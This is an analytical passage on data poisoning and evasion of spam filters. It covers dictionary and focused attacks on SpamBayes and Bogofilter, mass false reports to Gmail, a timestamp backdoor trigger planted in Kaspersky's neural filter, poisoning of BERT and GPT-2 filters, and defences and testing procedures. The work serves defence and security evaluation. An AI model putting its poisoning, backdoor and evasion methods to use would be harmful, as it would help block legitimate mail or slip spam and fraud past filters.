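Graham-Cumming tested this on a naive Bayes filter that trained itself on every message, using its own classifications as labels. The body of each attack message was one random eight-letter word. The headers came from real spam, so the filter always recognised the messages as spam. He mixed them with 10,075 messages from his own mail, 3,417 of them spam. The filter caught 99.80% of the spam without the attack and just under 97% with 100 attack messages for every real spam message.

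The attacker would have to send 341,700 messages to get 101 spam messages delivered, or nearly 3,400 for each. The attack also made the filter slightly better at recognising ham, because all messages now looked less like spam. Graham-Cumming calls the attack impractical and says the filter's owner can easily defeat it by deleting rarely seen words or by not letting the filter train itself on everything. He adds that it would take fewer messages against a filter that calculates each word's share of all the words in spam, since the attacker could put many random words in each message. SpamBayes and DSPAM instead count the messages containing each word, as Guillion and Graham-Cumming point out, so this shortcut wouldn't work on them.

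### False reports to a mail service

At a large mail service that learns from its users' reports, attackers can get a ham label more directly, by reporting their own spam as "not spam". This is the best-documented kind of poisoning in real use. According to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spammer groups report huge amounts of spam this way to mislead Gmail's filter. It saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

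Bursztein was working on Google's defences when he wrote this, so he was well placed to see the attempts. He doesn't say how many reports the attempts involved or whether any attempt changed what Gmail let through. His account shows that spammers thought the method was worth trying repeatedly, but the evidence doesn't show this for the dictionary attack.

He recommends three precautions:

- **Limit each source's influence.** No small group of users or IP addresses should supply a large part of the training data. The service can cap the number of examples it takes from each user, or give each further example less weight.
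- **Compare the new filter with the old one.** The service can run both on the same traffic before the new one takes effect, and look into large differences.
- **Keep a trusted test set.** A new filter must classify a curated collection of attacks and normal mail correctly before the service uses it.

A cap on labels per user raises the number of accounts the attacker needs. If the service accepted at most ten labels from each user, supplying 1% of a training set like Lowd and Meek's would take 500 accounts. Bursztein also describes black markets that routinely sell accounts and IP addresses, and says that limits on what each account can do helped to create them. How well the cap works therefore depends on what an account costs. The cap also reduces the influence of honest users who report a lot of spam.

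The comparison and the test set can detect a change that affects much of the mail. They are less likely to detect an attack meant to get only one campaign delivered, because a small group of messages barely affects the overall results and the trusted set may contain no similar messages.

Attackers also report legitimate content as abusive, to harm a competitor or take revenge. Bursztein shows a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. He advises services to check whether reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence before imposing a penalty. A mail service that followed this advice would be harder to turn against a rival's newsletter, but it might react more slowly when thousands of real users report a new fraud.

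### Poisoning neural and language-model filters

The derivation for SpamBayes doesn't apply to a filter built on a language model, because such a filter doesn't give each word a separate score. A model trained on a list of 90,000 unrelated words labeled as spam might learn only that lists of unrelated words are spam, which would do little harm to normal mail.

The length of the list is another problem for the attacker. The BERT and GPT-2 filters that Tang and Li trained in 2025 read at most 32 tokens of a message. If they read the opening and drop the rest, as is usual, they would learn only from the first few words of a dictionary message. The attacker would need at least 2,800 messages to expose such a filter to the whole Usenet list once, but fewer for a filter that reads more of each message.

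Tang and Li report that these filters are susceptible to data poisoning, but in their experiment no attacker adds mail to the training set. They train a filter on one collection, test it on another, and treat the mismatch as similar to poisoning. GPT-2 classified 98.82% of Enron messages correctly after training on Enron mail, but only 78.28% after training on mail that came mostly from a linguistics mailing list. BERT, trained on Enron mail, labelled 80% of legitimate text messages as spam. These results are a useful warning about training on the wrong kind of mail, but they don't measure how many malicious messages it would take to corrupt the filter, or whether RONI would catch them.

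A filter that only follows written instructions has no training mail to corrupt. But if the operator adds examples from user reports to those instructions, false reports could still reach the filter.

Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes a poisoning test that Kaspersky ran on one of its own neural filters, DeepQuarantine. The filter holds suspicious mail for a while so that the rest of the system can gather evidence and scan it again. It looks at the order of the technical header lines and at two of their values, the message's identifier (Message-Id) and the name of the program that sent it (X-Mailer), but doesn't read the message text. It trains on the verdicts of Kaspersky's main spam engine, so nobody labels its training mail by hand.

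The imagined attacker wants a rival company's mail quarantined. The attacker copies the style of the rival's headers, fills the message bodies with obvious spam, and sends the messages to Kaspersky's customers. The engine correctly labels them as spam, and DeepQuarantine learns that headers like the rival's are suspicious. Unlike Nelson and colleagues' attacker, this one chooses some headers. The sender's own software writes the Message-Id and X-Mailer lines, so a sender can forge them.

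The researchers added such headers to copies of the training and test data, in amounts from 0.1% to 10%. Once the poisoned share exceeded 5%, the model became very likely to quarantine the rival's real mail. With 100 million training messages, the attacker would have to send more than 5 million, which Kaspersky thinks its monitoring would probably detect. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since 5 million messages would have cost about $400 at the 2008 price for Storm's spam.

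A more selective attack needed far less mail. Some email programs write the time into the Message-Id, so the researchers gave the poisoned headers a timestamp matching the day the new model would go into use. The timestamp served as a backdoor trigger, a marker that causes the wrong decision only when it is present. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data, or 100,000 messages in a set of 100 million, was enough to make the model treat the rival's mail from that day as suspicious.

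Precision and recall stayed almost the same in both attacks, so the poisoned model would have passed the usual tests before release. This was partly because the test data contained the same share of poisoned headers as the training data, also labelled as spam, so flagging them counted as correct. The rival's real mail was also too small a part of the total to affect the scores much. A test on the rival's genuine messages, with independent labels, did reveal the damage, but a defender would have to know which company to check.

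Securelist also found weaknesses in other checks. An attacker can use a botnet to get around limits on how much training mail comes from one address, and a trusted test set goes out of date as mail changes. Standard statistical tests showed significant differences even between two models trained on clean data. With smaller samples, they often detected nothing, because the sample might not include any of the targeted mail.

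The researchers therefore measured how far the new model's scores for legitimate mail had moved from the old model's. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other. They compared models trained on clean data from different periods to learn how much movement is normal. This check flagged both the plain attack and the one timed for the release day, but no clean models.

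The poisoned model failed when the researchers set the timestamp a year after the release. No current mail carried the marker, so it behaved normally in every test and would have done the same in a trial on live traffic. Securelist concludes that a defender has to search the training data for possible markers. Removing the time from the Message-Id before training would eliminate this marker, but the attacker could look for another.

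The damage in this case would probably be smaller than Securelist suggests in saying the model could cut off the rival's correspondence with Kaspersky's customers. By its own description, DeepQuarantine only delays a message and delivers it after the second scan unless a new rule blocks it. A delay can still do harm if the message is a bid with a deadline.

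## Blocking one expected message

In the bidding case, a focused attack works by sending a customer spam that contains words the attacker expects in a rival company's bid, so that the customer's filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks the bid. This affects other mail much less than a dictionary attack does, because the attack messages contain the words of only one target message. The attack messages can also be as short as the bid, so the limit on tokens per message that Mason proposed against the dictionary attack wouldn't help.

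Before the experiments, the computer scientist Ed Felten suggested that a big spammer could add a chosen word to his spam so that recipients' filters would later misclassify legitimate messages containing it (reported in Boing Boing, 2004). One poisoned word is seldom enough to block a message, but an attacker who guesses several can do a lot of damage without knowing the whole text.

### How the scores of guessed and missed words change

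Take again the invented SpamBayes filter trained on 2,500 spam and 2,500 ham messages, and the word that occurs in 2 of the spam and 40 of the ham messages. Its score is 0.06. The filter now learns 100 attack messages containing the word as spam, so the word occurs in 102 of 2,600 spam messages:

- Raw score: (2,500 · 102) / (2,500 · 102 + 2,600 · 40) ≈ 0.71.
- Smoothed score: (1/143) · 0.5 + (142/143) · 0.71 ≈ 0.71.

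If the attacker fails to guess another word in the bid that started with the same counts, that word still occurs in 2 spam messages, but now out of 2,600 instead of 2,500. It therefore looks slightly rarer in spam, and its score falls from 0.058 to 0.056. This drop is small compared with the rise of about 0.65 for a correctly guessed word. Nelson and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted the words of three real target messages before and after an attack.

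The score of a name that the filter has never seen changes even more. It starts at 0.5, which SpamBayes ignores, and rises to 0.995 after 100 attack messages. If the attacker leaves the name out, its score stays at 0.5 and the name doesn't help the bid get past the filter.

The next table applies these scores to an invented bid. The bid contains ten ordinary words that each score 0.058 and two names that are new to the filter. SpamBayes ignores the rest of the text as neutral. The attacker again sends 100 messages.

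| Words the attacker guesses | Bid's spam score | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One name | 0.02 | Ham |
| Five ordinary words | 0.08 | Ham |
| Both names | 0.22 | Unsure |
| Five ordinary words and both names | 0.52 | Unsure |
| Eight ordinary words and both names | 0.92 | Spam |

The two names do more damage than five ordinary words, and they are probably the easiest part of the bid to guess. They do this much damage only if the rival is new to the customer, so an established supplier is harder to block. If the rival's name had already appeared in 200 ham messages and no spam, the same attack would raise the name's score from almost 0 to only 0.32, which still counts towards ham.

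Finding the bid in the spam folder and marking it as ham does little to repair the filter. One more ham message lowers a guessed word's score only from 0.71 to 0.70, so the filter might also send a second message from the same bidder to spam.

### The experiments on SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 20 ham messages chosen at random from the Enron-based collection. For each one, they trained SpamBayes on 5,000 other messages, half of them spam, plus attack messages with headers taken from real spam. To simulate partial knowledge, they gave the attacker a fixed probability of guessing each word in the target.

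With 300 attack messages and 30% of the words guessed, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, it misclassified 32%. A "changed" target is one the filter labelled spam or unsure, so an email program that leaves unsure mail in the inbox would still show some of that 60% there.

Twenty targets is also a small sample. If the 60% means 12 of the 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The targets weren't bids, either, and the simulated attacker was equally likely to guess any word. A real attacker would guess names and standard phrases more easily than prices or technical details, but some standard phrases would be so common that poisoning would hardly change their scores.

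The paper describes 300 attack messages as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is only 6% of 5,000 messages. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) repeats the 16% for a training set of 10,000, where 300 would be 3%. For 300 to be 16%, the set would need about 1,900 messages. Barreno lists 2,000 among the sizes tested, so the percentage may be left over from a smaller run. If the results also came from that run, the attacker needed a larger share of the training mail than the stated sizes suggest.

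The 32% also seems to conflict with Barreno's report that 100 attack messages and half the target's words get the target misclassified nearly 100% of the time, again for a mailbox of 5,000. The two figures would be consistent if the 32% counted only targets labelled spam and Barreno's figure also included those labelled unsure. Both works plot the two counts separately, but neither text specifies which count its figure refers to.

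Later results make this reading more likely. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues ran 35 focused attacks on training sets of about 1,000 messages. About ten messages in each set (1%) were attack mail.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Target labelled ham | Unsure | Spam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
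| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who guessed half the words got the filter to label 94% of targets as spam or unsure, but only 23% as spam. These figures are better for judging the risk than those of 2008 because they separate the two outcomes and the share of attack mail is clear. The risk also depends on the customer's email program. An attacker who guesses 30% of the words hides most targets if the program moves unsure mail out of the inbox, but only about one in twenty if it leaves that mail there.

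Barreno and colleagues also report that, averaged over 200 random targets, the attack had an effect comparable to that of the Usenet dictionary attack. Those targets may include only 20 different messages, because Barreno's 2008 account describes 200 runs as 20 messages attacked ten times each.

### Election emails written from a template

Unlike a bid, many important emails contain little new text. In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz tried to block emails from Helios, an online voting system. Helios fills in a template with the voter's name, voter ID and password, so an attacker can know most of the text in advance. A voter who never sees the email can't vote, and Helios takes no further action when someone doesn't vote.

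The researchers used Bogofilter, which Nelson and colleagues had expected to be vulnerable but hadn't tested. They trained it on Enron mail mixed with spam from other sources, using 11,000 messages in the run they plotted. Then they wrote 50 attack messages by alternating words from the Helios templates with typical spam words. Each message had 115 words, the average length of a real Helios email. The spam words don't affect the scores of the template words, but they make a recipient likely to mark the message as spam. After the filter had learned each attack message, the researchers had it classify 12 genuine emails from four made-up elections.

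The spam scores of the genuine emails rose sharply after only a few attack messages. Even when the researchers trained the filter on the whole collection, fewer than 50 attack messages sometimes pushed an election email above Bogofilter's spam threshold of 99%. They plotted an average score for each election, which doesn't show how many of the 12 emails crossed the threshold. Still, this is independent evidence from a second filter, obtained with attack messages that the researchers call crude.

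The experiment assumes that the victim marks every attack message as spam. Bogofilter can also train itself on its own classifications. With this option on, the victim doesn't have to mark the attack messages, as long as the filter already classifies them as spam. The training mail came from Enron, so it presumably contained no earlier Helios emails. If a voter had received and kept several, their filter would be harder to train to block the next one.

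The attack can reach many people through a shared filter. Jonker and colleagues point out that someone could open an account at a large mail service, send the attack messages to it and mark them as spam there, without writing to any voter. For this reason they didn't test the attack on Gmail, where it might have blocked email from real elections, so they don't know whether it would have worked there. Limiting how much the filter learns from each account would make the attack harder.

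### Why testing training mail for harm misses the attack

RONI measures a new message's harm on mail that the filter's owner already has, but a focused attack targets a message that hasn't arrived yet. In the example, the word that rises from 0.06 to 0.71 occurs in 42 of the 5,000 original messages. In a random sample of 50 test messages, an average of only 0.4 would contain it, and none would contain a name that is new to the filter. The test may therefore show no harm even though the attack message will help block the bid.

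Barreno and colleagues ran a somewhat larger version of RONI against focused attacks. It removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker guessed a tenth of the words, and 25% when the attacker guessed all of them. It also removed 3.1% of ordinary spam, so the 7% rate is only about twice the rate for harmless training mail.

When the attacker guessed every word, RONI raised the share of targets that stayed ham from zero to 21%, but the filter still labelled 66% of the targets spam. When the attacker guessed half the words, the share that stayed ham rose from 5.8% to 19%. Even without an attack, RONI raised the share of ham labelled unsure from 2.5% to 4.6% and made training take about a hundred times as long. For an organisation mainly worried about losing one bid, the protection is too limited to justify these drawbacks.

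RONI might do better if the customer added bids from earlier tenders to the test messages, or wrote sample bids containing the names of all the invited companies. An attack message would then worsen the filter's results on some of the test messages. Kaspersky's test of its own filter supports this idea, because checking the poisoned model on genuine mail from the imagined rival revealed the damage. However, nobody tried this in the SpamBayes experiments, and the defender has to know which messages need protection.

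### A later defence tested on broad poisoning

*A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes a filter that tries to separate attack mail from ordinary spam after the attack mail has entered the training set. An ordinary naive Bayes filter has one set of word probabilities for all spam. This filter can use two, and assigns each spam message to the set that fits it better. It uses a statistical criterion to decide whether the better fit justifies the second set. If most of the messages in one set look like ham, the filter discards that set as the attack. Unlike RONI, this method doesn't require a clean set of mail to start from.

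They tested the new filter on mail from the same collection as the SpamBayes experiments, with 15,977 training messages. The attack messages were labelled as spam and made up of random words drawn with the frequencies found in ham. When the attack came during retraining, the standard filter's accuracy dropped rapidly after more than 20,000 attack messages, while the new filter's stayed at around 90%.

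We can infer little from this result about the bidding case, because the attack was broad and Miller and colleagues measured overall accuracy, which would barely change if the filter lost one bid. A focused attack may also need only a few dozen messages. If the attacker mixes the guessed words with ordinary spam words, as in the Helios experiment, those messages may not look enough like ham for the filter to discard them. The method might still work, but someone would have to test it on particular target messages.

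### Protecting a particular sender or message

Other suggested measures rely less on recognising the attack mail, but none of the experiments described here measured how well they work against a focused attack.

**Trusted senders.** Jonker and colleagues suggest that voters put the election's address on a list of senders whose mail always gets through. This works however many words the attacker has guessed, because the word scores no longer matter. The filter should also require the message to pass sender authentication, or a spammer could forge the trusted address. This suits a known sender such as a bank. A customer inviting bids may not know who will bid, but could ask companies to register an address before the deadline. Alternatively, it could receive bids in a separate, unfiltered mailbox and have someone read everything that arrives.

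Training a separate filter for each user limits how far the damage spreads more than it protects the chosen victim. An attacker who poisons a colleague's filter doesn't affect the filter of the person who receives the bids. But Nelson and colleagues expect their attacks to work about equally well on a personal filter. A personal filter also has less training mail, so the attacker needs fewer messages to make up a given share of it. For a name that is new to the filter, the size of the training set makes almost no difference, since ten attack messages are enough to raise the name's score to 0.95.

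**Checks on word scores.** After each retraining, the filter could list words that have changed from strong evidence of ham to evidence of spam. A jump from 0.06 to 0.71 in one week should stand out, especially if the same few messages raised the scores of many words. New names are harder to judge, because a rival's name and the name of a newly advertised pill both start at 0.5 and rise quickly. Jonker and colleagues point out that the attacker can also send the messages slowly over several months. The check should therefore compare current scores with older ones as well as with last week's.

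**Holding back new training mail.** The attack has no effect until the filter learns from the attack messages. A customer could stop retraining when it publishes a tender and start again after the deadline. This would keep out attack mail written in response to the tender, but not mail from a rival who had prepared earlier, and the filter would not learn to recognise new kinds of spam in the meantime. To avoid that gap, the customer could keep retraining and run an old copy of the filter alongside the new one, as Bursztein recommends. In the example, the old copy would give the bid a score close to 0 and the new one could give it 0.92. Someone could review messages whose two scores differ this much. Some of these would be ordinary spam that only the new copy recognises, and their number would depend on how quickly the organisation's spam changes.

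Election officials could text voters that their voting details are coming by email and that they should check the spam folder if they don't see them. Similarly, a customer could promise to acknowledge each bid by telephone within a day, so that a bidder who hears nothing knows to call. Neither measure stops the filter from blocking the message, but someone will notice while there is still time to find it. An attacker would have to interfere with both channels, and guessing the words of an email doesn't help block a telephone call. The second channel can still fail, however, and Jonker and colleagues mention that researchers subverted the text-message channel of a Norwegian internet voting system.

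## Testing a filter against a stated attacker

Published success rates come from other people's filters and other people's mail, so an organisation that wants to know how exposed its own filter is has to attack it. The ordinary way to test a classifier is to hold back some labelled mail and count the errors on it. This gives a good estimate only if future mail resembles past mail, and it won't if senders rewrite their messages to get past the filter. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, therefore recommend simulating likely attacks before a classifier goes into use. The following procedure for mail builds on their method:

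1. Write down the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. Include how many messages the attacker controls, whether the filter trains on them, and which parts of a message the attacker can change.
2. Choose the attacks that this goal, knowledge and access allow, and leave out the rest.
3. Fix the false positive rate. For an evasion attack, set the threshold so that the filter blocks an acceptable share of ham, and then leave it alone. For a poisoning attack, blocked ham is often the damage to measure, so set the threshold on a filter trained on clean mail and keep it after the attack.
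4. Raise the attack's strength step by step, for example from 10 added words to 100, or from 0.2% of the training mail to 2%.
5. Report the result at every strength, including zero.
6. If the results call for a defence, add it, let the attacker respond to it, and test again.

The third step needs a large sample of ham, because a filter that blocks none of 300 ham messages could still have a false positive rate of about 1%. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 ham messages, and the filter must block none of them.

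The tester also has to decide how much of the spam to alter. Biggio and colleagues treat spam under attack as a mixture, which in simplified notation is

p(x | spam) = a · p_attack(x) + (1 − a) · p_normal(x)

where x is a message and a is the share of spam that the attacker controls. An evasion test applies the mixture to the test mail, and a poisoning test applies it to the training mail. The value of a matters when reading the results of an evasion test. If a is 0.5, a filter that misses every altered message can still appear to catch half the spam.

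### Security evaluation curves

A security evaluation curve plots a filter's performance against the strength of the attack. Biggio and colleagues drew such curves for a designer choosing between two kinds of linear filter, a support vector machine and logistic regression, each using 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. They trained all eight versions on the first 10,000 messages by date in the TREC 2007 collection and tested them on the next 10,000.

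The simulated attacker knew every weight and could change up to n words in each spam message. The attacker can easily compute the best attack by going through the filter's words in decreasing order of absolute weight. At each word, the attacker adds it if it is ham-like and missing from the message, or disguises it if it is spam-like and present, stopping after n changes.

Biggio and colleagues measured the area under the curve of spam caught against ham blocked, counting only false positive rates up to 10%. A perfect filter scores 0.1 on this measure, and a filter that catches nothing scores 0. Without an attack, all eight versions did about equally well. As the attacker changed more words, the scores fell at very different rates, reaching zero after 30 to 50 words, depending on the version. Logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly did best before the scores reached zero. A designer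 who tested only without an attack, or only at 50 changed words, would have had no reason to choose it.

Curves can also cross, meaning that a filter that performs better on clean mail can perform worse under attack. Biggio and colleagues found this when they poisoned the training data of a network intrusion detector. One setting was slightly better with clean training data but fell behind once attack samples made up about 1% of the data. The other hardly changed until attack samples exceeded 30%. The choice between the two settings therefore depends on whether an attacker could realistically supply about 1% of the training data.

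The spam curves show the worst case, in which the attacker knows the filter's weights. An attacker who doesn't know them would need to change more words. Biggio and colleagues also altered the filter's record of which words each message contained, not the emails themselves, so they didn't have to write messages that would still sell something. They acknowledge that the results depend on the data used and that their method gives only general guidance on simulating attacks.

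### Letting the attacker respond

A filter may do well in a test only because the tester chose the wrong attack. Biggio and Roli describe a detector of malicious PDF files whose developers tried the most aggressive evasion they could think of. The evasion worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files. The developers suspected that the detector's nonlinear design made it robust, but their attack was suited to linear classifiers. Later attacks that followed a detector's gradient showed that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

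Attackers can also switch to a method the test didn't cover. A test that only swapped words, for example, would have missed the change that began in 2005, when spammers started putting their text inside images, which text-only filters couldn't analyze. Defenders added software to extract the text, and spammers responded by covering the images with random noise. After adding a defence, the tester should therefore consider what a sender who knew about it would do next, and whether that sender would still need to get past the text filter.

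### A small game between filter and sender

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. A tester can use it to work out the attacker's response from what the attacker stands to gain and lose, instead of guessing.

Suppose a spam message scores 8 points above a filter's normal threshold and each good word lowers the score by half a point. The sender must add 16 good words to reach the threshold. A strict threshold, 4 points lower, raises the number to 24 but also blocks 3 of every 100 ham messages. The sender gains 20 for each delivered message and loses 1 for each added word. The filter's owner gains 1 for each correct decision, loses 1 for each missed spam message, and loses 10 for each blocked ham message.

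The table gives the owner's payoff for 100 spam and 100 ham messages, followed by the sender's payoff per spam message.

| Threshold | No added words | 16 added words | 24 added words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 200 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 0 / −4 |
| Strict | 167 / 0 | 167 / −16 | −33 / −4 |

If the owner chooses first and the sender can find out the threshold, the owner should set a strict threshold. The sender then does best by adding nothing, and the owner gets 167. With the normal threshold, the sender would add 16 words and the owner would get 0.

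If neither the owner nor the sender knows the other's choice, no pair of fixed choices is stable. Once the sender stops padding, the owner prefers to return to the normal threshold, which makes padding worthwhile again. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The only one here has both sides choosing at random, with the owner using the strict threshold a fifth of the time and the sender padding about one message in six.

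To reach these answers, the owner has to know what a delivered message is worth to the sender. If it is worth 30 instead of 20, the sender will add 24 words to get past the strict threshold and still gain 6. The owner's payoff is then −33, which is worse than the 0 from the normal threshold, because the strict threshold blocks ham without stopping any spam.

### A filter that expects disguised spam

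The payoffs in this example come from *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which describes a filter that accounts for the sender's likely response. The paper begins with an ordinary naive Bayes filter and a sender who makes the cheapest change that gets a message past it, if that change costs less than delivery is worth. The new filter computes its best reply to this sender.

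The reply changes how the filter estimates the probability of seeing a given message if it is spam. The filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the sender would have turned into this one. It also includes the probability that the message is unaltered spam, but only if the sender would have had no reason to change it. A message that falls just below the old threshold because of a few strong ham words therefore becomes suspicious.

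Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 ham messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The sender lost 1 point for each word added, 0.1 points for each letter in the added words, or 1 point for each word replaced with a synonym. A delivered message earned the sender 20 points, which allowed about 20 changed words or 200 added letters. The table shows how many spam messages the filter missed when it lost 10 points for each ham message it blocked.

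| Sender's method | Ordinary naive Bayes | Filter that expects the sender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No changes | 94 | Not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, paying by the letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The new filter did about as well against added words as the ordinary filter did with no attack. It blocked no ham in the two tests with added words and one ham message in the synonym test, while the ordinary filter blocked two in every case. The new filter could accept some suspicious-looking ham because a rational spammer would have disguised spam that looked like that.

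This is a best case for the filter, because its owner knew the sender's costs and the sender behaved as expected. The sender also knew every detail of the ordinary filter but didn't realise that the owner had replaced it. Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that the two sides are unlikely to know each other's costs and other parameters exactly, and leave imprecise knowledge to future work.

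In one experiment, the sender and the filter kept responding to each other. In each round, the sender learned a new naive Bayes model from the filter's decisions and chose new words to beat the filter. When the sender could only add words, the filter's results kept alternating between two levels. The filter learned to associate the current good words with spam, so the sender dropped them. Those words then became rare in spam again and useful in a later round. A tester who retrains the filter only once may therefore see just the better or the worse level, so running several rounds is safer.

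### When both sides move at once, or the filter moves first

Later models also allow for senders who care more about their own profit than about harming the filter. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2011) assumes that filter and sender choose at the same time, each knowing the other's objective and options but not its choice. The paper proves that exactly one Nash equilibrium exists under certain conditions. In the simplest case, one condition is that the product of two penalty parameters is at least 1. The first penalises large weights in the filter, and the second penalises the sender for changing messages.

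If there is more than one equilibrium, the filter and the sender may follow different ones, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. Repeated runs still found the same equilibrium when the product was as low as a quarter of the required value, but at an eighth or a sixteenth, some runs found different equilibria or none.

In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) model spam filtering as a Stackelberg game, in which the filter moves first and the sender responds after seeing it. They train the filter by looking for the weights that will perform best after that response. This model suits a public mail service, where senders can test messages on the filter before choosing what to send.

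They compared both kinds of model with ordinary filters on four collections of mail. Each filter trained on 200 spam and 200 ham messages drawn from the oldest 4,000, then classified the later mail in order of date. They divided each collection's later mail into 20 periods, giving 80 comparisons for each pair of filters. The best filter-first model did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. It did significantly better than the model in which both sides move at once in 16 comparisons and significantly worse in 14, so the order of moves made little difference on this mail.

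Assuming that the sender only wanted to harm the filter didn't help either. The version with this assumption beat the best filter-first model in 9 comparisons and lost to it in 48.

The gains varied with the data. On TREC 2007, most methods performed about equally well, probably because the collection covers only about three months and the later mail resembled the earlier mail. On mail from an email provider, the advantage was largest with few training messages and shrank as the training set grew to 3,200. An organisation with 5,000 training messages might therefore gain little. The test mail was real mail sent before these filters existed, so the results show how well the filters coped with changing mail, but not what would happen if a sender studied one of them and attacked it.

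The sender's costs are hard to estimate from past mail. Brückner and colleagues tried to choose the parameter for the cost of changing messages by checking which value worked best on the 2,000 messages that followed the training mail. Changing it made almost no difference on those messages, although the cost parameters had a much stronger effect on later mail. An organisation has the same problem when it specifies its attacker's budget, so it should repeat the test with several budgets, including one higher than it expects the attacker to have.

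### How tests mislead

Seven errors are common in tests of spam filters, and most of them leave a sign in the results.

- **Old mail.** The filter does well on an old collection but makes many more errors on last month's mail, even without an attack. Splitting a collection at random hides part of the problem, since the filter may train on later copies of the spam in the test. The tester should train on older mail and test on newer mail.
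- **Missing headers.** Spam passes far more often when the tester strips out most of the headers, as happened in the SpamAssassin rewriting experiment. A text-only test can measure the text classifier but not the whole mail system.
- **Spam that the filter missed anyway.** The attack has a high success rate, but so does the original spam. The tester should count only messages that the filter blocked before the attack and accepted after it.
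- **Feedback that no outsider would have.** The simulated attacker reads a score or a word weight that the real filter never shows anyone. The tester should repeat the attack with yes-or-no answers, or with scores from a surrogate trained on other mail.
- **Attack size counted only in messages.** An attack that makes up 1% of the messages may contain most of the words in the training set. The tester should report both shares.
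- **Few targets.** The success rate changes a lot when the tester leaves out one or two target messages. If an attack fails on all 20 targets, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%.
- **Altered messages that no longer serve the sender.** The message gets through, but the offer, the link or the payment details are missing or garbled. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a similar problem with malicious programs, which may crash or do something else after an attacker changes them. A program can be run to see whether it still works, but a person has to read the altered spam.

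### An organisation that expects competing bids

Suppose an organisation retrains a filter like SpamBayes every week on its latest 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and has invited companies to email bids for a contract. An attacker who wants to control 1% of the training set must get 50 messages into it. If the organisation receives 5,000 messages a week, the attacker has to send all 50 in the week before the last retraining that precedes the bid. If it receives 1,000 a week, each attack message stays in the training set for about five weeks.

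Those 50 messages can contain very different amounts of text. If an ordinary message has about 290 tokens, as in the SpamBayes experiments, 50 copies of a 90,000-word dictionary would make up about three-quarters of all tokens in the training set. Fifty focused messages of ordinary length would make up about 1%.

The organisation should test four attackers. None of them sees the filter's decisions.

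| Attacker | Knowledge | Test | Result to record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival bidder | The bidders' names, the tender documents and typical bid wording | Focused attack with 10, 25, 50 and 100 messages | Bids that no longer reach the inbox |
| Someone who wants the filter switched off | The organisation's language | Dictionary attack with 10, 25 and 50 messages | Ham labelled spam, and ham labelled unsure |
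| Invoice fraudster | How suppliers usually write | Blocked frauds, reworded by a language model | Frauds that now pass |
| Bulk advertiser | Public word frequencies | Blocked spam with 50, 100 and 200 good words | Spam that now passes |

Testing can leave out attackers who see the filter's scores, as long as outsiders never receive a header that contains one. An attacker needs a mailbox inside the organisation to test messages, so testing the filter against such an attacker can wait unless someone has recently stolen a password.

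The tester should start with the rival bidder's attack, because one lost bid could cost more than months of extra spam. Bids from earlier tenders can serve as targets, with the names changed to those of the companies invited this time. Someone who hasn't read those bids should write the attack messages, using only public documents. Some of the names should be new to the filter and others should already appear in the ordinary mail it was trained on, since new names are much easier to poison.

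The invented bid from the focused attack shows why the number of attack messages should rise in steps. The bid contains ten ordinary words that suggest ham and two names that are new to the filter. The table gives the bid's spam score when the rival guesses both names and some of the ordinary words.

| Attack messages | Both names and five words | Both names and eight words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (0.2%) | 0.05, ham | 0.11, ham |
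| 25 (0.5%) | 0.36, unsure | 0.57, unsure |
| 50 (1%) | 0.43, unsure | 0.58, unsure |
| 100 (2%) | 0.52, unsure | 0.92, spam |

If the email program moves unsure mail out of the inbox, 25 messages are enough for the attack, so a test at 1% alone would overstate how many the rival needs. If unsure mail stays in the inbox, the same test would show no harm, even though twice as many messages could send the bid to the spam folder.

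The organisation should decide before the tests which results would make it act. If 50 or fewer attack messages keep out of the inbox even one test bid that would otherwise have reached it, the organisation should take bids through a separate, unfiltered mailbox. The published focused attacks at 1% suggest that this will probably happen. Even if all 40 test bids arrive, the true loss rate could be about 7%, so this result would be weak evidence of safety. The organisation should confirm each bid by telephone in any case, because this takes little effort.

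For the dictionary attack, a reasonable limit is an extra 1% of ham labelled spam or unsure, or 25 messages in every 2,500. If 50 attack messages push the filter past this limit, the organisation should screen new mail before training on it, rather than train on everything it receives. SpamBayes mislabelled about a third of its ham at this attack strength, so an unprotected filter of the same kind would almost certainly exceed the limit.

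If reworded invoice frauds get through, a stricter text filter would probably block real invoices too. The organisation would do better to confirm any new bank details by calling a number it already has for the supplier. Bulk advertising that gets through is mainly a nuisance, and retraining the filter on the padded messages may be enough.

After each change, the organisation should test again, assuming the attacker knows about the change. For example, if it opens an unfiltered mailbox for bids, a rival can flood that mailbox, so the organisation should check whether staff could still find one bid among a thousand junk messages before the deadline.
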